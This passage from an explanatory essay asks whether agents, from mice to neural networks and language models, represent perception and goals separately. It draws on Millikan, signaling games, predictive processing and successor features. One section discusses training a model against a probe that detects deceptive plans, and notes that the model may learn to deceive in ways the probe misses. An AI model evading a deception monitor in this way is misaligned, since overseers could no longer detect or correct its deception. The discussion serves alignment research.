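probe reading = a × m + b × u + d × k

A probe for the model's own goal should have a large a, with b and d near zero. If b is large, the probe responds to the user's wish. If all three are large, the probe responds to anyone's wish about the file, so its reading from a novel or an email would be worthless as evidence about the model.

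Setting m is the hard part. If the investigator states the aim in the prompt, the probe may just be detecting another stated goal, which is also a problem for the preference vectors described earlier. Training an aim into the weights, as Marks and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the aim appears nowhere in the conversation. The investigator can then compare two models, one trained to keep files and one to delete them, on the same text.

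Even then, "the model's own goal" may need a narrower definition, because a network can play many characters. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models detect injected concepts best when they speak as the assistant persona they acquired in later training. They conclude that the ability emerges mostly from this later training, not from the earlier training on large amounts of text. A model may therefore report its states better when it speaks as the assistant than when it speaks as Damien Kross. If its goals also depend on the character, the investigator would have to repeat her eight prompts for each one, and count the assistant's aim as somebody else's whenever another character is speaking.

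## Must perception and motivation be stored separately at all?

The tests described so far work best on an agent that stores what it perceives separately from what it pursues, so that an experimenter can change one without changing the other. Some agents may not store them separately. In a mouse that has only ever run to cheese, a single signal could both record where the cheese is and send the mouse there. It would then be a mistake to ask whether that signal is a perception or a motive.

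### One signal that describes and directs

The philosopher Ruth Millikan thinks many animals use signals of this kind. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) names them after a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Her simplest example is the call a hen makes when she finds food. The call is directive because its function is to bring the chicks to the hen. It is also descriptive because it serves that function only if there is food where she is. A chick that hears the call runs to her without having to form the belief that there is food, recall that it wants to eat and conclude that it should go.

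Millikan argues that a single state that both represents the world and directs action is more primitive than a separate belief and desire. An animal that stores the food's location separately from its desire for food needs some way to combine them, because the location alone doesn't make it move and the desire alone doesn't determine where it goes. The toy mouse combines them by multiplying c by h. Millikan expects that separate beliefs and desires evolved later, from states that did both jobs.

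Honeybees are a harder case. A returning bee's dance shows other bees where nectar is and sends them there. Millikan mentions evidence that the dance first makes bees mark the place on an inner map, and that they ignore a dance that puts nectar where they know there is a large body of water. Bees evidently check the dance against what they already know. But Millikan says the mark on the map may itself be a pushmi-pullyu representation, provided bees use it only to fly there.

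By that standard, channel 55 in the maze-solving network could be both a belief and a motivation, in which case Turner and CatGoddess would both be right. That depends on what else the network does with the channel. If the value head also used it to forecast reward, the channel would be better described as a plain record of the cheese's position.

Marc Artiga, another philosopher, thinks this classification is too broad. Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* starts from a theory that Millikan and many others accept, in which every representation has a consumer, a mechanism that uses it to produce some effect. If a representation directs whatever effect it is supposed to produce, then every representation directs something. Even my belief that there is an umbrella in the cupboard would be partly a command. To separate the cases, a definition has to consider how much a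 signal leaves open.

### How much does the signal leave open?

The philosopher David Lewis proposed such a definition in 1969, using a model of two agents. The sender sees the state of the world but can only send messages, and the receiver sees only the messages but can act. Each follows a rule:

sender's rule: state → message

receiver's rule: message → act

The sender and receiver both earn a payoff that depends on whether the act suits the state. Lewis classed messages by which side has more discretion, as Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) explain in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*. A message is indicative, like "the door is closed", if the receiver has to decide what to do with it, and imperative, like "close the door", if the sender has already decided.

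In the simplest signaling games, neither the sender nor the receiver has any discretion. Each message goes with one state and one act, so there is no fact about which of the two it means (Huttegger 2007, *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*). Huttegger then adds a choice about who deliberates, and uses it to interpret the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The snake call is closer to an indicative because the monkeys stand up and look around before deciding what to do, while the leopard call is closer to an imperative because it usually sends them straight up a tree.

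Another definition uses probabilities and is easier to apply to a network. Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, attributes it to Kevin Zollman. A message is indicative if it fixes the state but not the act, and imperative if it fixes the act but not the state. Suppose the toy mouse seeks cheese half the time and avoids it half the time, the cheese is equally often on either side, and the mouse always takes the direction its network favours. The table shows what an observer can infer when a signal is +1:

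| Signal | Chance that the cheese is on the left | Chance that the mouse goes left | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| c (position) | 100% | 50% | Indicative |
| ch (product) | 50% | 100% | Imperative |
| h (seek or avoid) | 50% | 50% | Neither |
| c in a mouse that always seeks | 100% | 100% | Both |

The last row is a pushmi-pullyu representation. It has the same activations as the first row and differs only in the range of things the mouse might do. An experimenter who trains an agent on one fixed goal may therefore create the ambiguity she is trying to resolve.

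The third row shows that a search for imperative signals would miss h, the mouse's motive. On its own, h gives no information about either the cheese's position or the next move. It matters only in combination with c. The search would instead find ch, a command to go left.

Zollman's definition covers only what an observer could infer from a signal. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, call this informational content and write it as a list of probabilities:

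informational content of M = ⟨P(S₁ | M), P(S₂ | M), …⟩

A signal's informational content can be separated from its functional content, which depends on the states that made the signal useful. Suppose nine out of ten alarm calls for snakes are false. The informational content is a 10% chance of a snake, but the functional content is "snake", because the calls are useful only when there is one. A probe recovers informational content. To find a signal's functional content in a trained agent, an investigator would also have to know which situations in training made the signal useful.

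Lewis's model fits communication between animals better than processes within one animal. Martínez and Klein (2016), in *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, apply it within a single organism and conclude that pain is mostly a command. Planer and Godfrey-Smith are more cautious about applying it to neurons, which create new patterns of activity as well as pass messages along. They add that being downstream of a signal is not enough to make something a receiver, and that people are quick to see signs where the model fits only partly. A middle layer of a network has no obvious sender or receiver, so calling its activations descriptions or commands may suggest more structure than it has.

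### Separate stores for beliefs and desires

Steve Byrnes, who raised the first-person problem, takes nearly the opposite view of the human brain. He holds that it keeps beliefs and desires in different places and updates them in different ways. People can want something without expecting it, and expect something without wanting it. He offers a deliberately oversimplified model in which desire is a learned linear function of thoughts:

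valence of a thought = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each x is the activity of one part of the thought, and each w is a learned weight. A positive valence marks the thought or plan as good, and a negative one as bad. Suppose a plan to cross a wet corridor for some cheese activates "cheese" and "wet feet" at 1 each, with weights of 3 and −1. The valence is 2, so the plan is attractive. If the cheese then makes the animal ill and the weight for "cheese" drops to −2, the same thought has a valence of −3, even though the animal's picture of the corridor has not changed.

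In this model the x's learn from prediction errors and the w's learn from reward. Byrnes says language models have no such division, and he calls this a huge difference between them and brains. A language model uses the same weights to predict text and to choose what to write, and reinforcement learning can change any of them.

In 2026 he used the difference to reopen a question that many safety researchers consider closed, which is whether to use interpretability tools in training. Suppose developers have a probe that detects deceptive plans, and train a model on

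reward = task score − penalty × probe reading

The standard objection is that the model can earn this reward by becoming honest or by continuing to deceive with activations the probe doesn't recognise. Training changes the weights that produce the activations, so it can reduce the probe's accuracy. Byrnes accepts the objection for language models.

Byrnes thinks that brains do something similar without this problem. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must be turning a belief into a reward signal, much as the probe does. In his model, that signal changes only the desires. The belief that the friend is suffering comes from learning to predict the world, and the reward can't directly change it. If the deception probe worked the same way, the penalty would make deceptive plans less appealing to the AI but leave intact its understanding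 of which plans are deceptive, so the probe could still read that understanding.

The protection is only partial. Byrnes later added a case in which the AI already has two deceptive plans, one that triggers the probe and one that doesn't. If it happens to try the second, it earns more reward and will try it more often. It could also reach an undetected plan gradually, through plans that the probe only partly detects. He claims only that the approach is less obviously doomed than the same training in a language model, because reward can't directly create a new way of representing deception.

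One reader suggested imitating the brain by letting the penalty update only the parameters responsible for desires. Developers would first have to find such parameters in a language model, or train the model to have them, and it isn't clear that they can do either easily. The argument also relies on a simplified account of the brain that many neuroscientists would dispute.

### Could a desire be a strong prediction?

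Some of those neuroscientists want to explain behavior without desires. In their theories, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and it can reduce an error either by revising the prediction or by changing the world to match. On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it predicts that it won't be hungry. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) calls this a "desert landscape" view of the mind and argues against it.

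The theory has to explain why a person reaching for a mug doesn't just correct the false prediction that her hand is already there. Its answer is precision, the weight the brain gives to each source. In the simplest version,

estimate = (p × predicted position + e × sensed position) / (p + e)

where p and e are the precisions of the prediction and the evidence. Say her hand is at 0 cm and the mug at 30 cm. With p = 1 and e = 9, the estimate is 3 cm and the prediction gives way to the evidence. With p = 9 and e = 1, the estimate is 27 cm. The prediction survives, and the arm moves to make it true.

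But in the second case the brain also represents the hand as 27 cm from where it is. Yon and colleagues object that people can watch their own movements while making them, and correct a reach when something disturbs it halfway. One state cannot represent both that the hand is at her side and that it should be at the mug. A thermostat that stored its reading and its target as one number would have the same problem.

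The theory also has difficulty explaining addiction, because some people expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel driven to take it. It has the same difficulty with obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people feel strong urges to perform actions that they believe have no effect. Defenders can appeal to newer models that make separate predictions about the world and about one's own actions. Yon and colleagues would welcome that, but note that it would bring back the distinction under another name.

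### Perception that depends on the goal

An agent might also have separate beliefs and desires but perceive only what its goals make relevant. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that the descriptive and evaluative sides of an agent's picture of the world arise together from its goal. They define a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Two distributions belong to the same "telic state" if the agent prefers neither:

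P ~ Q if P is at least as good as Q and Q is at least as good as P

In their example, someone can walk to a park by six routes. If she only wants to reach the park, the routes are equivalent and form one state. If she also wants coffee on the way, they split into two states, one for the routes that pass her favourite café and one for those that don't.

Amir and colleagues predict that brain areas usually thought to encode either states or values actually encode both. They call their predictions speculative, but cite recent findings of value signals mixed with map-like signals in the prefrontal cortex. Finding both signals in one area wouldn't show that the two are inseparable, since a single layer of the toy network can contain c and h as two independent numbers.

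Their theory also needs some knowledge that doesn't depend on the current goal. The walker must already have a map showing the café to work out which routes pass it. Amir and colleagues assume for simplicity that the agent's model of its environment stays fixed. They expect experiences that serve the same goal to look different at the sensory level and become more alike at more conceptual levels, so their claim is mainly about later stages of processing.

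*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) offers a milder version of this view. A driver who knows all the bike paths in a town will probably leave them out when she plans a route by car, because they can't change her choice. An investigator who probed her plan for bike paths would find nothing, though she could describe them if asked. Similarly, a failed probe of an artificial agent may reveal something about its goals. For example, if a network has stopped distinguishing cheese from cork, it is unlikely to be pursuing cheese.

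### Building the division in

Engineers don't have to wait for training to separate the two. An agent with successor features stores what it expects to encounter in one place and what each thing is worth in another. Its designers first choose features φ, such as touching cheese or touching water, and write the reward as φ · w. For each action a in state s, the agent learns

ψ(s, a) = expected total of φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …

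where φ₀ stands for the features it meets now, φ₁ for those one step later, and so on. The action's value is then

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

This resembles Byrnes's formula, with forecasts in place of thoughts. Suppose a mouse stands at a fork with cheese two steps to the left and water three steps to the right, and γ is 0.9. The entries of ψ are 0.9² = 0.81 for the cheese and 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 for the water:

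| Turn | ψ (cheese, water) | Q when w = (10, 5) | Q when w = (2, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (0.81, 0) | 8.10 | 1.62 |
| Right | (0, 0.73) | 3.65 | 3.65 |

The mouse goes left with the first w and right with the second. Switching w leaves ψ's forecasts of cheese and water unchanged, while moving the water closer would change ψ but not w. Experimenters have struggled to find this double dissociation in ordinary networks, but here it is built into the design.

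The separation is incomplete because ψ depends on the policy. Suppose a mouse is trained with w = (10, 0), which gives water no value, and the water is in a side room off the right-hand corridor. The mouse always walks past that room, so the water entry of ψ is correctly 0 for both turns. If an engineer changes w to (0, 5), both turns have a value of 0, and the mouse has no reason to go right even though water is three steps away, because ψ still predicts what the mouse would encounter while pursuing its old goal. Designers can reduce the problem by storing a separate ψ for each of several policies and choosing the action with the highest value under any of them.

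### Does training keep the parts pure?

In the fork example, the designers decided what each entry of ψ means. If the network learns its own features and is trained only on Q, it can split Q between ψ and w differently. Reversing the sign of the cheese entry in both ψ and w gives −0.81 × −10, which is still 8.10. The network could even use a single feature, "reward", with a weight of 1. ψ would then be an ordinary value estimate, and w would contain no information about what the agent pursues.

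Abel and Ho have a useful way to describe this. They borrow the distinction between syntax and semantics from linguistics, and treat the numbers in a reward function as the form of a goal and a preference ordering over policies as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. If an agent ranks outcomes by expected utility u, then a × u + b gives the same ranking for any positive a. They also discuss reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards without changing the best behaviour if the additions have the form

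γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

for some function Φ. A runner could reward herself for getting faster this way, as long as she also penalised getting slower. Otherwise she could collect rewards for ever by slowing down and speeding up again. An investigator who compares two agents' internal rewards might therefore find very different numbers behind the same goal.

The form can also be too weak for the meaning. Abel and Ho report a proof that some sets of acceptable policies can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current situation. A small case shows why. Suppose a mouse passes two forks and should turn the same way at both. Write the total rewards as LL, RR, LR and RL. If each turn earns its own reward regardless of the other, then

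LL + RR = LR + RL

so the two acceptable routes can't both score higher than the two unacceptable ones. The designers can fix this by giving the mouse a record of its last turn and adding a feature for "same turn as before". Then w can reward the right thing, but part of the goal has moved into the description of the world.

Chen's simulations suggest what learning does when a clean division is available but not required. In his game, the sender sees two facts, A and B, and sends a message with two parts. The receiver sees the message and a third fact, C. A determines whether the receiver can act on B alone or must also consider C. In a clean code, one part of the message always tracks A and the other always tracks B. Chen interprets the part that tracks A as a marker of whether the message is imperative or indicative, though he allows that it may just describe A.

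There are 8 clean codes and 16 mixed ones that achieve the same reward. In one mixed code, the second part of the message reverses its meaning whenever A changes, just as the product ch does when the mouse switches from seeking to avoiding. When simple reinforcement learners settled on a perfect code of either type, it was clean about a third of the time. Clean codes make up 8 of the 24, so learning showed no preference for clean parts.

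These learners drew balls from urns and had no neural network, so the proportion may not carry over. Training on many goals could favour a cleaner division between perception and motivation. An agent that handles 25 cheese positions and 4 attitudes to cheese can learn all 100 combinations separately, or it can learn the 25 positions, the 4 attitudes and one way to combine them. The maze mouse was trained with only one attitude, so separating the two would not have reduced the number of combinations it had to learn.

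### What each view predicts

The views can be compared by imagining a mouse that has just lost its appetite for cheese while the maze stays the same:

| View | What a probe should find | Can an edit change only the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| One signal does both jobs | The cheese signal fades along with the pursuit | No |
| Separate beliefs and desires | The cheese's position is as readable as before | Yes, by changing the weights on thoughts |
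| Desires are strong predictions | The mouse's estimate of its own position is no longer pulled toward the cheese | No, because the edit also changes what it registers |
| Goals shape perception | The cheese stays readable near the input but may fade in later layers | Perhaps, until perception adapts |
| Successor features | The forecasts in ψ stay the same until the mouse learns from its new behaviour | Yes, by changing w |

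More than one row can apply to the same agent. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, and object only to the claim that no level does. Likewise, a mixed signal in one layer of a network doesn't rule out separate signals in another.

Byrnes's view gives a weaker prediction for language models than for brains. He says that language models lack separate parts with separate learning rules, but training could still have produced separate directions within the same layers. His argument implies that such a division would be fragile. If developers trained a model against a probe that relied on the division, that training could remove it, so an investigator would have to repeat her tests after every round of training.
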